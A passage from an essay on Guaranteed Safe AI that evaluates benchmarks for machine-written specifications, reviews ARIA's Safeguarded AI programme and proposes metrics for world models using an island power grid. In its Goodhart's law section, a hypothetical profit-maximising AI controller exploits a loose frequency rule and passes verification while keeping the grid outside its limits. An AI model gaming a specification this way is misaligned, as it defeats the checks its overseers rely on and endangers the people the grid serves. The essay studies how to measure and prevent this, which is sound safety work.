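CLEVER's history shows how much the measured error rate depends on the search method. One automated method found counterexamples in 10 of its tasks, though these could be due to the program as well as the specification. Another method, which tested the specifications themselves, flagged 18 tasks, an error rate of 11%. The AI agents then found 80 flawed references, which raised the rate to 50%. Expert opinion isn't a safe substitute for these searches. *Intent Formalization* describes a specification that expert reviewers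 had labelled "strong" before automated tests showed that it was incomplete.

### Current scores for machine-written specifications

Several 2025 and 2026 benchmarks combine these measures to grade specifications that language models write for software.

| Benchmark | Tasks | How a specification passes | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVER | 161 in Lean | Proof of equivalence to a reference | 67 tasks (42%), Claude Opus 4.6 |
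| VERINA | 189 in Lean | Accepts all the right outputs and rejects all the wrong ones in a test set | 95 recorded passes (50%), GPT-5.6 Sol |
| VeriContest | 1,006 in Rust | Equivalent precondition, and a postcondition that passes the positive and negative tests | 57.16%, GPT-5.5 |

The VERINA figure comes from Nair and colleagues, who compared four ways of prompting the same language model. They warn that they haven't rechecked the passes. Of the specifications that didn't pass, 76% had triggered an error in the testing software, so a low score may be weak evidence about the specifications.

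Scores also depend on the edition of the benchmark. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) quotes a score of 48.31% for GPT-5.5 from an earlier edition with 946 scored problems.

Language models score lower when they specify whole systems. In *TLA+-Bench*, Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write specifications in TLA+, a language engineers use to describe how the parts of a system interact. A model checker tested whether each specification had the required properties. The strongest language model was correct 16% of the time, or 26% when given the names used in the interface.

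Writing proofs used to be the harder task. In May 2026, the best language model could prove only about 14% of VeriContest's programs correct on its first attempt. By October, Serbanuta and colleagues had AI-written proofs for all 1,007 problems in the edition they used, at a median cost of $1.20 per proof. However, they had translated the task into Lean and let the AI agents retry. Specification scores might rise as quickly.

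The work of Serbanuta and colleagues shows the difference between checking a proof and checking a specification. Lean checked every proof, with no need for sampling. The specifications also had to be translated, and the test suites could validate only 658 of the 1,007 translations. AI agents reviewed another 169 individually and a sample of 40 from a further 178, and found no errors.

Another problem arises when the AI system writing a specification can see the program to be tested. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models write specifications from a written requirement and a C program that might be wrong. Their benchmark has 500 correct programs and 903 incorrect ones, all written by people. An incorrect program should fail verification against a faithful specification. Some incorrect programs passed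 because the specification was too weak to expose the bug, and others because the language model had described what the program did instead of what it was required to do. More elaborate prompting didn't fully solve this.

The same thing could happen on the island if an AI system writes a specification after studying a controller that lets the frequency fall to 49.3 hertz. It might write "never below 40 hertz", which is too weak, or "never below 49.3 hertz", which copies the controller's fault. Wang and colleagues also found that reasoning about a program in ordinary language predicted whether it met its requirement better than the formal specifications did. A funder should therefore count how many incorrect systems a specification rejects, as well as checking that it accepts a correct one.

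### From code to physical and social harm

The procedures themselves apply to a grid specification. Engineers can check it for vacuity, test it on broken controllers, compare it with labelled logs and search for disagreements between authors. They can also score it separately for accepting too much and for rejecting too much.

The answer key transfers much less well to safety specifications. Most programming tasks have right answers, and contest websites can check whether a program is correct. A short program's effects are all in its output, and a tester can run it thousands of times without hurting anyone. But to see what a broken battery controller would do, engineers usually have to run it in the world model. If the model leaves out voltage, running mutants in it won't reveal that the specification leaves out voltage too.

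Measurements and standards can partly settle what counts as physical harm. Engineers know what frequencies damage equipment, and a regulator can decide whether a brief excursion is acceptable. A panel that applied those rules to the same logs would probably label them consistently. If the logs were fixed in advance and kept secret, the score would be repeatable, comparable across specifications and fairly hard to game. How well it reflected real safety would depend on whether the logs covered the important dangers.

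For social harm, even the labels are disputed. A message that one person finds persuasive may seem manipulative to another, and its effect may appear only months later. Testers can't plant a known case of mass manipulation the way they plant a wrong number in a program's output. They could ask a panel to label conversations, but a different panel might label them differently. Djaffal and colleagues' semantic checks of world models had a similar weakness, because the researchers used their own judgement to decide what counted as a pass.

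### Whether marking unsafe regions is enough

Proponents of GS AI reply that a specification doesn't have to define harm in general. It can define the states that a system must avoid in one setting, and leave the system's usefulness to a separate requirement. The island only needs limits on frequency, voltage and battery charge. Dalrymple and colleagues give other examples, such as limiting how dangerous a molecule proposed by a medical AI system may be, and building a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens. They add that safety can be easier to define for a whole system than for its parts. For example, engineers can say that a car must not hit anyone without formally defining what a pedestrian looks like to a camera.

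A specification can also be deliberately stricter than necessary. Young, who doubts that anyone can specify harm completely, proposes hardware limits on a machine's speed, force and reach. A circuit breaker, for example, trips at a given current regardless of what the software does. Such limits are easy to score because engineers can measure these quantities.

Critics answer that the harms people fear most from advanced AI have no measurable boundary. A limit on a robot's force, for example, doesn't restrict what the robot persuades its owner to do. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a robust rule against harmful advice from a chatbot would need a very detailed world model, and that harm is vague, with borderline cases that remain controversial. Young observes that people haven't fully specified harm even in medicine, after millennia of effort.

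The proponents' answer works well for the island and for a synthesizer with a fixed list of pathogens, but it doesn't work for open-ended advice or persuasion unless the specification forbids nearly all communication. So people could score specifications for some valuable uses of AI long before they could score one for a general assistant.

Proponents also argue that an explicit specification can be audited, unlike a set of principles that a neural network interprets in its own way. The programming benchmarks support this, but an explicit specification helps only if somebody audits it. CLEVER's references were explicit, short and public, but half of them contained arguable errors. Because the references were explicit, Sosso and colleagues could identify each error, and the benchmark's developers could confirm and correct it.

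### Goodhart's law and the search for loopholes

A specification is usually a proxy for what people want. Under Goodhart's law, a proxy that tracks their wishes in ordinary conditions may stop doing so once something optimises against it. Suppose nothing in the island's old controller rewarded large swings, so windows with a normal average almost never contained excursions. The average rule would then match the islanders' judgement on nearly all the old logs.

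Now a new AI controller maximises profit subject to the average rule. It charges the battery hard for 20 minutes while power is cheap, which pulls the frequency down to 49.2 hertz. It also sells power for 20 minutes while the price is high, which pushes the frequency up to 50.8 hertz. The average is 50 hertz, so the verifier approves the plan even though it keeps the grid outside its limits for 40 minutes.

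Even a much better specification, one that wrongly accepts only one plan in 10,000, can fail this way. A controller that compares a million plans will find about 100 that are wrongly accepted. If going against the islanders' real wishes is profitable, the most profitable plan is likely to be one of those 100. The error rate is 0.01% for plans chosen at random but could be close to 100% for the plan the controller chooses. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate when the AI system is a strong optimiser or planner.

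They try to reduce the pressure by requiring that a system can satisfy a specification completely. Once the risk is below the agreed limit, the system gains nothing by lowering it further, so it has no incentive to distort the measure to raise its score. This helps if satisfying the specification is the system's only objective. The island's controller also has a profit objective, so it will still have an incentive to get around the specification wherever compliance costs money.

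A test on old logs can't measure this. The islanders could instead train several controllers to earn as much as the specification allows inside the world model, and show the panel what each one does. The score would be the share of these controllers that the panel accepts. The average rule would probably fail at once. A better rule might pass until somebody built a stronger optimiser, so the islanders would have to repeat the test whenever they replaced the controller.

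## Milestones a research programme could set

A funder has to choose its tests before the work starts and write them into contracts. ARIA, the British agency, faced this task when it set up Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to develop and demonstrate GS AI. Its first director was David Dalrymple, first author of the 2024 paper that named the field. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, explained what ARIA would fund and how it would judge each part:

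- Theory: mostly by how much the participants built on one another's work, and partly by subjective review.
- Software: by whether it met the requirements that the theorists had set.
- User interfaces: by reviews from people across the programme.
- Machine learning: by benchmarks that the teams working on applications would build for their own fields.

Only the benchmarks could show whether a world model fits the world, and Dalrymple left their content to the application teams. Reuse is a sensible way to judge mathematics meant for others to build on, but theorists could all build on a framework that describes no real system well.

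Dalrymple also set conditions for the first applications. Scientists should already understand the phenomenon and be able to measure it, and small differences in its starting state shouldn't greatly change its later behaviour. The field should already have predictors or controllers to compare new ones with. Ideally, the same problem should also come in five sizes, from almost trivial to one whose solution would be "a game-changer".

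An electrical grid meets these conditions fairly well. The conditions make progress easier to measure, but they exclude most of the cases that critics raise, such as the effects of a new virus or a persuasive message. Dalrymple didn't apply them strictly, since his list of candidates included weather prediction, which is highly sensitive to its starting state.

The final test was to be a demonstration in at least one narrow domain where full deployment of AI tools would be worth billions of pounds. The tools would have to improve on both the performance and the robustness of existing operations.

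### Asking applicants for metrics

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (February 2025), a call for teams to build the software and interfaces, has a section headed "Technical metrics", but the work would still be judged by the theorists' requirements and the users' reviews. After 12 months, ARIA would decide whether each team should continue. It would judge the software teams by how fully they had worked out what the theorists needed.

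ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a second call in April, went further. It offered £18 million to a single organisation for all the machine-learning work. One of its four objectives was to build world models that people can audit, that agree with current science and predict the effects of any relevant intervention. Applicants for the full award would have to propose quantitative metrics for each objective and measure a baseline with off-the-shelf tools. They would also have to forecast how the scores would change over two years, allowing for general progress in AI as well as their own work.

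These questions are useful because a baseline shows whether a score is impressive, and the forecast helps a funder avoid paying for improvements that would have happened anyway. But each applicant would have chosen its own metrics, so ARIA couldn't have used the scores to compare applicants. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the full call in June, repeated the questions. It allowed up to ten pages for all the technical answers and up to 40 for governance, funding, security and other organisational matters. The winner would have settled its milestones with ARIA at the start of the project.

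ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) reported that the agency had stopped the selection without choosing a winner. Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so many of the capabilities he had wanted to fund would probably arrive without ARIA's help. He had already thought it more likely than not that ARIA would choose no team. His explanation did not concern metrics, so the cancellation is not evidence of whether metrics for world models worked.

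According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA later also dropped a planned call for applications to cyber-physical systems, which combine software with physical equipment, and shifted its main focus to cybersecurity. Existing projects continued, including one whose team interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work. But the programme lost its most obvious opportunity to test world models against physical systems.

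### Scope, scale and red teams

Nora Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director. Her new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), describes the frontier along two axes. Scope is the kind of system that people can model and verify, which grows as they move from discrete to continuous states, or from software alone to software that controls machinery. Scale is how close the verified product gets to deployment, from toy examples to systems that survive real-world change and attack. The programme will have succeeded in the narrow sense if it produces "credible proof points" before it ends in 2027.

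Neither axis measures how well a model matches reality. A team that replaced a sound model of a discrete system with an unsound model of a continuous one would still have advanced in scope. Ammann writes that, as verification grows, trust concentrates in the specifications and the surrounding assumptions, so people must audit them carefully. She gives no numerical measure of how well the assumptions fit reality.

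According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the theory teams aim to "soundly over approximate" a wide range of domains, and they intend to produce a dissertation-length definition of modelling languages. These languages would let people write sound models but wouldn't guarantee that any particular model is sound.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for work on cybersecurity, comes closest to a test of assumptions. Three to six "blue teams" will work in eight-week cycles, spending the first six weeks building security software and verifying it with machine-checked proofs. An independent red team, which can watch the work throughout, then has a week to break the result. In the last week, the blue teams study the red team's report and choose their next target. ARIA wants a red team because a specification may be incomplete, the threat model may omit real attacks, and other assumptions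 may fail in deployment.

The criteria for success include the precision and completeness of the specification, the realism of the threat model and performance under red teaming, but they have no pass marks. Judges might disagree about whether a threat model is realistic, but they would probably agree about whether an attack succeeded. Even so, the number of successful attacks would be hard to compare between teams or over time, because each team has its own target and usually changes it every cycle. The red team's searches are also short. Its budget of £2–3 million comes to between £57,000 and £86,000 per exercise if five teams each complete seven cycles. According to its funding page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA has yet to announce the teams.

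ARIA hasn't published a pass mark for a world model, but the island's funder could set some. The figures in the five milestones below are illustrative, and islanders willing to accept more or less risk would choose different ones.

### Blind prediction of staged events

Researchers who predict the shapes of proteins have held a blind contest, CASP, every two years since 1994. The organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured or will soon measure, but haven't published. Entrants predict each shape from the protein's sequence, and independent assessors score the predictions. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of about 92 out of 100. Because the answers were secret, this score couldn't have come from tuning on the test.

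Weather forecasters have a way to allow for easy tests. They calculate a skill score,

skill = 1 − (forecast error / reference error),

where the reference is a simple forecast, such as the average weather for that date. If the island's model is off by 0.04 hertz on average and the operator's existing simulator is off by 0.10, the skill is 0.6. A calm month lowers both errors, so it flatters the model less than a plain average would.

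Both precedents reward the closest prediction, whereas a GS AI model must allow for whatever happens. The island's contest would therefore check whether the real outcome falls within the range the model allows. The organisers would publish a catalogue of 500 interventions, each combining an event, such as disconnecting a generator, with a battery charge, a temperature and a level of demand. Each team would submit its model and a program that calculates the allowed range of frequencies for any intervention. The organisers would lock the submissions, then draw 59 interventions at random. Engineers would carry these out on the real grid, with diesel generators on standby.

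A model passes only if it contains the recorded frequency in all 59 cases. The organisers can then be at least 95% confident that it is wrong about fewer than 5% of the catalogue. That bound is far from the 10⁻⁷ per second of operation that the islanders want, but the test would expose a bad model quickly. The interventions take two and a half days at one an hour, plus the wait for cold nights. The test is also strict, because a model wrong about only five of the 500 would fail nearly half the time.

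The organisers shouldn't save effort by repeating a few interventions, because repeating one adds little information about the others. If they drew ten from the catalogue and staged each six times, a perfect record would still be compatible with errors in about a quarter of the catalogue.

The result means little without a measure of tightness, and a funder may be tempted to combine the two. Statisticians have a score for a range [l, u] that should contain the outcome x with probability 1 − α. It is the width of the range plus a penalty for a miss,

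(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from x to the range),

and lower is better. A forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what she really believes. With α at 1%, that means a range which leaves out the most extreme 0.5% of outcomes at each end. This is a virtue in weather forecasting, but in a safety model it rewards leaving out the rare outcomes that the proof has to cover.

The catalogue is the easiest part to manipulate. A team that helped write it could leave out the conditions its model handles worst, so the organisers should let rival teams add entries. The operator will veto any intervention that might black out the island. The organisers should publish the vetoed entries so that nobody assumes the model passed them.

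### Paying people to prove the model wrong

Software companies pay outsiders who report security bugs. The island's funder could likewise pay for evidence that the real grid does something the model rules out, including things nobody thought to put in the catalogue.

The rules might offer £50,000 to the first person to produce such a recording from tamper-proof sensors on the island within six months. Claimants could search old records or propose experiments for the operator to stage. An independent panel would feed each recording into the model and check whether the model allows it. If the model only limits probabilities, the panel could require that a claimant's hypothetical bets against the model multiply the starting stake a thousandfold.

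An unclaimed prize may mean only that nobody looked. The funder could therefore begin by hiring searchers for a fixed number of hours and planting errors for them to find. Suppose she alters 20 limits in the searchers' copy of the model, and they find 15 of the alterations and three genuine errors. If genuine errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the searchers have found about three-quarters of them, so the estimated total is

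3 × 20/15 = 4,

and about one remains. This paid search has to come before publication, because afterwards the searchers could find the planted errors by comparing the two copies. The model would pass if the searchers found at least 18 of the 20 planted errors and no genuine ones, and nobody then claimed the public prize.

The estimate will often be too optimistic, because a wrong number is easier to plant and to find than a missing cause. The size of the prize matters too. If catching the battery's slow response costs £200,000 in instruments and work on winter nights, a £50,000 prize will go unclaimed however bad the model is. The funder could raise the prize by £10,000 a month and report the amount at which somebody first claims it, as a rough measure of what it costs to find an error. A bounty also gives modellers an incentive to leave an error in the model and split the prize with a friend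 who reports it.

Modellers can also protect themselves by narrowing what they claim to cover. ARIA limits its cybersecurity call to "pure cyber" attacks, which excludes social engineering, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels (leaks through effects such as power use). It cites an estimate that pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks. This is a reasonable scope for a project, and ARIA acknowledges that the other attacks need other defences. But any report that a red team failed to break a verified system should also state that, on that estimate, most of the cost comes from attacks outside the test. On the island, the funder could review ten years of disturbances and publish the share that falls within the model's stated scope.

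### Tightness in megawatts

A model that passes these tests may still be too loose to use. The ambiguity diameter is awkward for comparing different kinds of model, and the islanders care about a simpler quantity, the amount of diesel generation they have to keep running in case something goes wrong.

The funder could give every team the same battery controller and verifier. For each model, the verifier would find the smallest diesel reserve with which it can prove that the 0.1% limit holds. Suppose the operator keeps 10 megawatts running today.

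| Model | Blind test | Reserve needed for the proof | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Passes | 14 MW | Fails, because it costs more than current practice |
| B | Passes | 8 MW | Passes |
| C | Fails | 6 MW | Not ranked |

Dalrymple's requirement of an existing baseline is useful here because it sets the pass mark, which is any reserve below 10 megawatts. A set of equations and a neural network are also scored in the same unit, provided the verifier can handle both. The funder has to keep the verifier fixed, because otherwise a better proof method could lower the reserve without any improvement in the world model.

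The quickest way to improve this score is to narrow a limit in the model without justification, so evaluators should test the model on a new draw of 59 interventions after every revision. But retesting also gives a bad model more chances to pass by luck. A model that is wrong about 5% of the catalogue has about a 4% chance of passing a single draw, but a 56% chance of passing at least one of 20. Two attempts a year would be a reasonable maximum.

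### Hours of expert time

Most of the work in verification used to be writing the proofs. According to ARIA, verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, which is roughly five hours a line. AI has since greatly reduced the work some proofs take, as the results on VeriContest showed, but people still have to read the world model and the specification. If a team of grid engineers needs three years to do that, few islands will ever have a model they can trust.

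To measure how much work it takes to check a model, the organisers could plant 20 errors in it, some of them wrong numbers and others deleted causes. Two pairs of engineers who did not help build the model would each get 400 hours to find the errors, including time to learn the notation. They could use any AI tools the modelling team supplies. The model passes if each pair finds at least 18 of the 20 errors and makes no more than ten false reports. In later years, the organisers would cut the allowance to 200 hours and then to 100.

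If a pair finds 18 of 20 planted errors, we can be 95% confident that it catches at least 72% of similar errors. The organisers would want to plant more for a dangerous application. Even so, this test would give "fully audited" some meaning in Level 3 of Dalrymple and colleagues' ranking, because an audit would come with an estimate of how much it misses.

Planting errors would also be a better way to judge the interfaces for auditing models than the user reviews ARIA planned to use. Users may enjoy an interface that makes them feel confident and still overlook errors, and planted errors would show whether they do.

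A team could lower its hours by leaving things out of the model, because a shorter model is quicker to read. The organisers should therefore compare hours only between models of the same grid that have passed the blind test. They also need new auditors from time to time, because auditors who have done several rounds will learn where the organisers tend to hide errors.

### A year in control

Hatfield-Dodds asked advocates of GS AI for a demonstration project, on which he already had a bet. Betting is good discipline for a funder because both sides must agree in advance on what would prove one of them wrong. Neither "credible proof points" nor the "compelling proof-of-concept demonstration" that Dalrymple promised in 2024 would settle a bet, because each side would have its own idea of what is credible or compelling.

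DARPA's HACMS programme provides a precedent in software. Red teams attacked real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter, that ran formally verified components, and Ammann reports that those components withstood the attacks. The demonstration tested resistance to hackers, so it is weaker evidence about models of physical surroundings.

The terms for the island might require an AI controller with a machine-checked proof to have run the battery for a full year by the end of 2029. Its developers would publish the world model, the specification and a single bound on the real failure rate before that year starts, and the bound would include their allowances for model error and failed rescues. The grid operator, who has no stake in the bet, would count the 10,000-second windows in which the frequency left the band.

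A true risk of exactly 0.1% would mean about three bad windows a year. If the published bound is 0.1%, the terms could state in advance how many bad windows would count against it.

| Windows with an excursion | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 0 | The bound passes, with 95% confidence |
| 1 to 6 | Undecided |
| 7 or more | The bound fails, because a true bound would give this result at most 4% of the time |

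A controller with a tenth of the permitted risk would have a perfect year about 73% of the time. These figures depend on the windows being independent, but a stormy year could produce several bad windows from a single cause. The terms should include a rule for counting those.

Dalrymple also wanted the AI system to outperform existing operations. The operator could toss a coin every Monday to decide whether the AI controller or the old one runs the battery that week, and then compare their costs. The comparison would be fair, but the AI controller would run the battery for only half the weeks, so the demonstration would take two years.

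Developers could win by handing control to the fallback whenever conditions look difficult, so that the world model is tested only in calm weather. To prevent this, the terms could require the AI controller to be in charge for 90% of all hours and at least half of the stormy ones. The terms should also name the site, since otherwise the developers will look for an island with mild winters and steady demand. The two sides might also agree that, of Dalrymple's five problem sizes, only the fourth counts, which he describes as pushing the limits of what seems practical today.

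### Separating the programme from general progress

The funder should take a measurement at each exam to answer ARIA's question about general progress in AI. The organisers could have the best off-the-shelf AI system write a model of the island without the funded team's help, then enter that model in the same tests.

Suppose that, at the start of the programme, the off-the-shelf model contains the real outcome in 20 of the 59 interventions. Eighteen months later, the funded team's model contains it in 50, and a model from the newest off-the-shelf system contains it in 44. At most six of the 30 additional successes are due to the programme, because the other 24 were available without it. ARIA made a judgement of this kind when it cancelled the £18 million award. It cited measurements on software tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A score for world models would have been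 more direct evidence.

The blind test and the audit take weeks, so they could serve as DARPA's "mid-term exams". The public bounty and the year in control are better suited to the end of a programme. The milestones differ in how well they pass the five tests for a crisp metric.

| Milestone | Defined in advance | Repeatable | Comparable across models | Hard to game | Tied to safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
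| Blind prediction | Yes | Yes, with a new draw | Yes | Mostly, if rivals can add to the catalogue | For conditions in the catalogue |
| Paid search | Yes | Partly, since searchers differ | Partly | Partly | Strongly if it finds an error, weakly if it doesn't |
| Reserve in megawatts | Yes | Yes, with the same verifier | Yes | Only with retesting | Only after the blind test |
| Audit hours | Yes | Roughly | For the same grid | Partly | Indirectly |
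| Year in control | Yes | Slowly and at great cost | For the same site | Partly | Yes |

Most of these tests require either staging events or having years of records. Events are easy to stage in pure software. For a model of human psychology, the organisers could write a catalogue of persuasive messages and try them on volunteers, but an ethics board would veto the messages that matter most for safety. The organisers could still run the contest and publish a score, but most of the dangerous cases would be listed as untested.
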